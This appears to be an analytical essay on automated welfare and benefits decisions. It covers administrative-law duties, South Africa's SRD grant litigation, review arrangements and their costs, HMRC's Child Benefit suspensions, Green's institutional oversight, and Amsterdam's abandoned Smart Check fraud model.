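In 1976 the English education secretary ordered a newly elected council in Tameside to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for the grammar schools in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help. The House of Lords ruled against him, and Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

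The benefits officer should determine whether the woman had undeclared income, and checking only whether two figures differ does not settle that.

Samiul Huq argued in December 2026 that, where AI materially influences a decision, the duty to inquire covers the system as well as the case. The authority should inquire into whether the software is suitable and reliable for this use, and the more it relies on the output, the further it should inquire. Having each officer test a fraud model in six minutes would make little sense, so the authority has to do this work and tell its officers what it found. Huq is writing about decision support, which Oliver Butler calls "augmented" decision-making and which largely falls outside the safeguards in Article 22C.

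The duty is limited, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that the authority chooses which inquiries to make. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with them, even if more checks would have been sensible. Paul Craig, whose administrative law textbook Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because an authority that relies heavily on a system needs information about the system's reliability to make a rational decision.

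Suppose an office bought a fraud model after reading the supplier's claim of 95% accuracy and never tested it on its own claimants. A judge applying the ordinary standard might find this careless but not irrational. A judge following Craig could ask whether the office had done enough, given that people's rent was at stake. Craig's approach would therefore help more claimants, but Huq's requires less of the courts, and they are more likely to accept it.

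The equality duty can be a stronger basis for a claim. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it by never checking whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's wish to keep its data confidential as an excuse. Sales would let courts use a *Tameside*-style duty in a similar way, to require reasonable examination of the risk of bias. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he would also have the authority explain how its system works, because the claimant cannot. Sales wants judges to extend the time limit for bringing a case more readily, because it is normally three months at most, which is very little time to find out how a secret score works.

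The Law Commission of England and Wales published its fourteenth programme of law reform in September 2025, committing itself to a project on public-sector automated decision-making. The programme does not change the law, so an adviser should check whether the Commission has since issued proposals.

### The South African relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It is now worth R370 a month, or about US$23. From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software checked each application against government databases and the applicant's bank account, and it refused the grant if more than R624 had come into the account during the month. When the two checks conflicted, the bank check overrode the database check.

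In Daily Maverick, two lawyers for an organisation that joined the case as a friend of the court describe someone with no income who collects relatives' contributions for an aunt's funeral. If the contributions come to R900, that person loses the grant for the month. The check could not show what a deposit was for, and nobody asked about it.

The databases caused other wrong refusals. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, recorded that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable. People still appeared on the unemployment insurance, student aid or tax databases long after they had stopped receiving money. The government argued that applicants should keep these records up to date. Twala called this argument absurd, because the databases belong to the government.

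#### A tribunal that could not hear anything new

People who were refused could appeal to an independent tribunal, so the system did have human review. But the regulations barred them from submitting evidence they had not given when they applied, and the application form accepted only the information it asked for. The tribunal could reverse a refusal, but it had no way to learn about the funeral, so its review of that refusal would have been nominal however careful and independent its members were.

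*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the campaigners' argument that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. If both of the campaigners' figures are right, either almost everyone who appealed had been rightly refused or the tribunal could not detect the errors. The rule on evidence makes the second explanation quite believable.

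The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow, but argued that a wider one would deal with any mistakes. Twala disagreed, because an applicant would still have no money for food while waiting for the appeal.

#### What the High Court decided

In January 2025, Twala declared the rules behind the bank and database checks unconstitutional and invalid. He also struck down the bar on new evidence in appeals and ruled that people must be able to apply at the social security agency's offices. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, so contributions to a funeral would no longer count as income.

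He accepted that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, but he objected to using that protection to save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for about 10.5 million, and he found that the barriers were there to keep the number of recipients down. More reviewers would not have fixed this, because they would have had to apply the same definition of income and would have refused the same people.

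Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes a steep fall in recipients to the updated digital process, but that April's regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the figures do not show how much of the fall automation caused.

The judgment supports human review less than it may appear to. Twala relied on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance, and he did not hold that a person must make these decisions. He even objected to letting officials resolve conflicts between the two checks without a rule to guide them. His order also left in place the requirement to appeal online, so someone who applied at an office because she had no smartphone would still need one to appeal.

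In England, a ruling against a whole system would be harder to win. Sales explains that the Supreme Court will strike down a policy that cannot operate lawfully, or that will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material number of cases. A general risk of unfairness isn't enough. The South African checks might meet that test, given what the government admitted about its databases, but a claimant with less evidence might win only her own case.

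#### The appeal

In *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, Damons (2025) reports that Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance, as friend of the court, argued for the point Twala had left open. It relied partly on South Africa's data protection law, which limits purely automated decisions and gives people a right to human intervention.

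The judges reserved their decision, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*. An appeal normally suspends a South African order until the higher court rules, so anyone who wants to rely on Twala's judgment should first check whether the higher court has ruled. About nine million people are currently approved for the grant, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026).

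### Questions for a court or ombudsman

The details differ between countries, but a judge or ombudsman with a file from an automated system can start with these questions:

| Question | What to ask for | What nominal review looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law allow this body to decide in this way, and did the official whom the law names decide? | The statute, any delegation and the log of the case | A signature under a result that the officer never considered |
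| Did the person know the case against her and have a chance to answer before she lost the money? | The letter, its date and the date of the last payment | An invitation to comment that arrives after the stop |
| Could anything she said have changed the result? | The officer's powers, and examples of exceptions | The officer listens, but the system accepts only wage figures |
| Did the authority find out enough about the case and the software? | The records that the officer opened, and tests on the authority's own cases | Two wage figures and a supplier's brochure |
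| Are the reasons the ones that produced the decision? | What the system and the officer recorded at the time | A rationale that someone wrote after she complained |
| Can someone independent correct the decision on new evidence, and get the rule changed for others? | The appeal rules, and what the office did after earlier reversals | A tribunal that sees only what the software saw |

Most appeal procedures do not address the last question, because a successful claimant gets her own money back but the software stays the same. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that impartial review should lead to remedies for both the outcome and the rule.

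Several of these questions overlap with the ones about dignity, since a person who can answer the case against her before she loses anything is better off by both standards. The two standards can lead to different judgments when the law permits something humiliating. The South African application form asked people with almost nothing how they obtained their basic necessities and how much they had received in gifts and donations. Twala found the form's questions legitimate because the answers help to show whether someone has an income. A person who has to list her neighbours' charity on a government website may still feel degraded.

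A kind official can also break the law. Suppose the statute gives the benefits office no discretion over late declarations. The officer telephones the woman, hears about the funeral and the hospital, and continues her payments. The woman has received the attention that most accounts of dignity call for, but the officer had no power to give her the money, and the office may later ask for it back. Another kind officer might promise her that nothing will happen, then find that the decision belongs to another department.

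A court can cancel an unlawful decision, but it can rarely do anything about a lawful one that an office handled rudely or slowly. British ombudsmen investigate maladministration, which can include rudeness and delay, and they can recommend an apology or compensation even if the decision stands. If the woman's benefit rightly stopped but nobody would speak to her for six weeks, she should probably complain to the ombudsman rather than to a court.

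## Choosing an arrangement, or doing without the algorithm

The benefits office's software recommends 10,000 stops a month, and 600 of them are wrong. The office could handle them in five ways:

- The software stops the benefit and sends a letter, and no human takes part.
- An officer signs every stop after about thirty seconds.
- An officer spends thirty minutes on the file before each stop but contacts nobody.
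- The software stops the benefit, and an officer reviews the case if the claimant asks.
- An officer speaks to the claimant before the stop and may depart from the recommendation.

The questions about dignity and administrative justice overlap, so one table can apply both sets to the woman with the unexplained 1,400 euros:

| Question | No human | Signature on every case | Full file review before the stop | Review on request after the stop | Conversation before the stop |
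|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can she reach someone who can understand her? | No | No, the officer sees only a screen | Only through letters already in the file | Yes, if she asks | Yes |
| Can facts outside the file change the result? | No | No, nobody looks for them | No, though the officer may notice facts on file that the software ignored | Yes, if she supplies them | Yes, as far as the law allows |
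| Are the reasons genuine and specific enough to dispute? | Yes if the letter names the payroll entry, no if it gives a risk score | The same, because the officer has none to add | Yes, the officer takes them from the records | Yes after the review, but perhaps not in the first letter | Yes, and they can deal with what she said |
| Did the right official decide, and can that official defend the decision? | Nobody decided, so a statute must allow this | In name only | Yes | Only the second decision | Yes |
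| Can she respond before she loses the money? | No | No | No, unless the office invites her to write | No | Yes, if payments continue until then |
| Did the office find out enough? | No, it has two wage figures | No, it has two wage figures | Often, if the answer is on file | Only about people who ask | Usually, though some people will mislead the officer |
| How much officer time does it take a month? | None | 83 hours | 5,000 hours | 295 hours if 590 people ask | 7,500 hours at 45 minutes each |

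The table leaves out whether someone independent can correct the decision and get the rule changed for others. None of the five arrangements makes this possible without a separate appeal.

Having a human sign every case takes 83 hours a month and gives almost the same answers as having no human. The conversation gives the best answers, but at €40 an hour it costs €300,000 a month, compared with €200,000 for the silent file review and about €12,000 for review on request.

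### Who asks for a review

Review on request looks like a bargain at that price, but it helps only people who ask. If 20% of the 600 people wrongly cut off ask for a review and 90% of them win, the office puts this many cases right:

600 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 108

The other 492 people stay without money they are owed. The reviewers are very good at their job, but the arrangement corrects only 18% of the errors because few people ask for a review. Perfect reviewers would raise the number of corrected errors from 108 to 120, while a clearer letter that doubled the share of people who ask would raise it to 216. A careful team that reviews every file could prevent 285 wrongful stops. For review on request to correct as many, 53% of the people wrongly cut off would have to ask.

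The average also doesn't show who asks for review. Suppose that 300 of the 600 people find official letters easy to read and 300 do not. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second ask, the total number of requests is still 120, but the office restores benefits to 81 people in the first group and only 27 in the second. Publishing the 90% success rate will not reveal this difference. Even the 108 people who won had no rent money while they waited.

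Some people whose benefit rightly stopped will ask too. If 5% of those 9,400 do, the office has another 470 requests, or 590 in all.

### Matching the arrangement to the decision

Software can decide alone, with review on request, if the rule leaves no room for judgment, the data are reliable, a mistake would do little harm and the letter makes it easy to spot. A fee based on floor area is a good example, if a statute allows automation. If the office has recorded the wrong area, the owner can see that on the bill and call. Stopping housing benefit also follows a fairly strict rule, but the payroll data do not show what a payment was for, and someone can lose their home because of a mistake.

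Full file review suits decisions that depend on documents the office already has, such as whether a set of receipts supports a claim. It is a poor choice for discretionary decisions, which need a conversation because the facts that matter most, such as a funeral or a hospital stay, are often ones the forms didn't cover.

Software can still help officials choose whom to interview. The Dutch Algorithm Register entry *reexamining benefit recipients* describes a risk score that a municipality uses only to invite people to an interview, where an employee assesses whether they are entitled to the benefit. A wrong score can lead to an unnecessary interview but can't by itself take away someone's benefit, though some groups may still face more interviews than others.

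Many offices have too many cases to hold a 45-minute conversation with everyone. The benefits office could instead write to all 10,000 people, name the payroll entry, and keep paying while they reply. If 3,000 dispute the entry or give a reason for it, officers need 2,250 hours to talk to them. Spending six minutes on each of the other 7,000 files takes another 700 hours. The office would need about 25 officers, compared with 63 for a conversation in every case. But some of the 7,000 people who did not object never read the letter, and the office must not repeat Robodebt's mistake of treating silence as an admission. It should use the six minutes to look for signs that someone is ill or has moved, and try to reach those people again.

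### When none of the five is good enough

If an office cannot pay for 25 officers, or if its rule is wrong whoever applies it, the office could let software make only favourable decisions, such as granting or continuing a benefit, and leave every decision to stop a benefit to a person. A mistaken approval usually does less harm than a mistaken stop, although the claimant may have to repay the money later. Claimants whom the software does not approve may wait longer, and officers who see only those files may come to treat a referral as a sign of fraud.

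In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on its algorithms, asks why the city does not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

#### Stopping payments only after contact

HMRC, the UK tax authority, has suspended Child Benefit payments to people it suspected of living abroad before asking them whether they were. It piloted the use of travel records to find these claimants in 2024 and began the first rollout in August 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, it had suspended payments to 23,794 people by October. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning. HMRC had dropped an early check of payroll records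 that it had used in the pilot, and nobody had formally assessed the risks of decisions like this one.

HMRC soon brought the payroll check back and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to prove they are eligible before it suspends payments. This is a clear improvement, but someone who never opens the letter still loses the money.

Waiting is also expensive. If the housing benefit is €500 a month and the office waits a month in all 10,000 cases, it pays €4.7 million to the 9,400 people who should have lost their benefit, and then has to recover what it can. If officers reached everyone within a week, it would pay them about €1.1 million. The office has to weigh this cost against the hardship of the 600 people it would cut off by mistake if it didn't wait. That hardship rarely appears in an agency's accounts. HMRC counted £60 million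 in savings from its first rollout, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

#### Paying for independent help with appeals

The government could fund advisers who help people challenge decisions. If their help raised the share of wrongly cut-off people who ask for a review from 20% to 60%, reviewers who found for 90% of them would correct 324 cases instead of 108. The money should not come from the benefits office, which could cut the advisers' budget if they won too often. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* calls for accessible, affordable and effective remedies, but treats them as only part of what is needed. Advisers help individual claimants but do not fix the software, which will keep making the same mistake.

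#### Auditing the whole system and reopening similar cases

A system-wide audit examines whom the software selects, what happens to them at each later step, and whether the pattern changes over time. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an independent audit of this kind, which used five years of decisions from a working public employment system to examine disparities between groups. According to the paper, there are comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed public systems.

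Auditors usually compare groups they already suspect the system of treating differently, such as men and women. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an "unsupervised" tool, which searches the data for groups with unusual results and doesn't need a list of groups to compare. Such a tool could reveal, for instance, that a fraud model treats young women in shared housing badly even though it treats women as a whole fairly. But it may also pick out groups whose results differ by chance or for a good reason, so someone still has to judge what it finds.

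Once the office knows why an error happens, it can look for everyone affected. Suppose that late holiday pay caused half of the 600 wrongful stops, including 54 of the 108 that reviewers corrected. The office searches its records and finds 1,000 stops in which an employer made a payment after the job had ended. Reviewers have already corrected 54 of these. Checking the other 946 for thirty minutes each takes 473 hours and restores benefits to 246 more people, none of whom had to ask. That costs about €77 per person, compared with roughly €700 for each wrongful stop prevented by a full review of every file.

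The search works only if the office has kept the data behind each decision. The office should also cancel any debts and penalties that followed from the error, and correct the rule before the next monthly run.

#### Withdrawing the system

Some systems should not continue in any form. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) covers an algorithm that Idaho used to set care budgets for people with disabilities. A lawsuit made the algorithm public, and the court found it arbitrary and unconstitutional. Besides the childcare scandal, the Netherlands had SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Courts generally examine a system only after it has been running, when people may already have lost money.

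### Green's institutional oversight

Green wants governments to make that judgement earlier. He proposes "institutional oversight", which would apply to high-stakes uses of algorithms and replace human oversight as the main safeguard. It has two stages, and an agency would have to complete both before using the algorithm.

#### A written justification with evidence

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies its plan. The report must first address whether an algorithm should have any part in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

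An algorithm is trustworthy in Green's sense if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at the task in question, if the outcome it predicts can be measured properly, and if outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. Whether officials happen to trust it is irrelevant. The standard rises with the stakes, so a wage match that is wrong in 6% of cases might be good enough for sending reminders but not for stopping rent money. Green combines the two considerations as follows:

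| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is not trustworthy | Mainly or only people decide, with an algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| The algorithm is trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with an algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

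If an agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination improves decisions and that people can do the oversight planned for them. Green suggests running laboratory experiments first with members of the public, because these are quick and harm nobody, and then with the officials who would use the system. In 2022, he found that no existing policy required such tests before launch.

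The report must include a plan for monitoring the system later, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Spatola also proposes that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to the software.

#### Public approval

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the plan.

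For state and federal agencies, Green proposes a version of notice-and-comment, the American procedure for making regulations. An agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and explains how the final version takes account of them, and courts often check whether it did so. This is weaker than the Cambridge procedure because a council can refuse permission, while members of the public can only object.

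Public comment can still expose a bad system. In another case in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, officials released an algorithm for comment, and outside researchers found that it had logical errors and would cause severe cuts for a large group of residents.

#### Cost, expertise and political capture

A small town may not be able to afford two rounds of experiments. Testing 40 officers for a day would cost the benefits office about €12,800 in staff time, which is little compared with the monthly cost of reviewing every file. But the office would also have to establish the correct answer in each test case. A town that makes 50 such decisions a year might reasonably decide to do without the software. To limit the burden, AlgorithmWatch recommends a short first assessment for every system and a full public report only for those that show signs of risk. The report becomes more demanding as the signs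 accumulate. Towns that buy the same system could also share the tests, though each would need to check its own data and staffing.

Expertise is harder to get. If nobody at the agency can evaluate a fraud model, the supplier will write the justification, and the councillors who vote on it may understand it even less than the agency does. AlgorithmWatch wants independent centres of expertise and access to data for researchers. These would help councillors who want to ask difficult questions, but wouldn't ensure that anyone does.

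A vote can also give a harsh system more legitimacy. Benefit claimants are a minority, often an unpopular one, and a council that has promised savings may be glad to approve software that finds more fraud. Suppliers can lobby, while the people most affected may not know about the consultation. Green's bans on certain uses would offer some protection, but politicians would have to agree to them too. Courts therefore remain necessary even where the public has approved a system.

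Green argues that reviewing individual decisions can't repair a faulty system. If officials often need to override an algorithm because it is inaccurate, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If the algorithm ignores something the decision depends on, the agency should add that factor or stop using the algorithm. Even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system just, and their good work could make it harder to argue for removing the system.

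This is convincing for errors that recur, such as averaging a year's income over every fortnight, but less so for facts nobody could have listed in advance. Developers cannot add a field for every event that might matter, so an officer who departs from the software because of a funeral has not necessarily exposed a flaw in it. Green's grid allows for this by leaving discretionary decisions mainly to people. Institutional oversight can therefore determine whether and where an office needs reviewers, but it cannot do their work.

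### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested an algorithm with unusual care and then abandoned it before fully adopting it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select new welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been selecting the applications, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of incorrect applications. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

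The model was a glass-box system, so people could see how it used each of its 15 factors. These included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes the human review that would follow when the model flagged an application. One employee would check whether the application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff also received training and instructions to prevent automation bias. These steps could protect an applicant from a wrong refusal, but none of these employees could tell from a single file whether the model was selecting too many people from one group.

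#### Results before and during the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results in detail. The original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by some measures and against Dutch applicants by another:

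| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then adjusted the weight of each past case in the training data until the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

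Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the adjusted model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Its main effect was to increase the number of investigations, and it was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed one.

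The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but the test for bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications, whereas the Pulitzer Center reports that a human also reviewed each application. Lighthouse Reports also relied on the city to run its tests, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures. On either account, Amsterdam could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

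The extra investigations may have occurred because the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while the old process flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this problem by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias has no such simple explanation.

#### Who decided, and what came next

The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that profiling everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other factors in response, but went ahead with the project. Elected councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

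In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because he could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

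Green's procedure would have given councillors a vote before the pilot, but they might well have voted yes. The laboratory results were good, the worst bias seemed to have gone, and several expert bodies had approved the plan. The decisive evidence came from real applications. An agency should therefore ask for approval twice, first for a small trial in which a flag has no consequences for the applicant, and then, after the trial results are public, for full use.

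After Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, bias remained in its welfare system because the city went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
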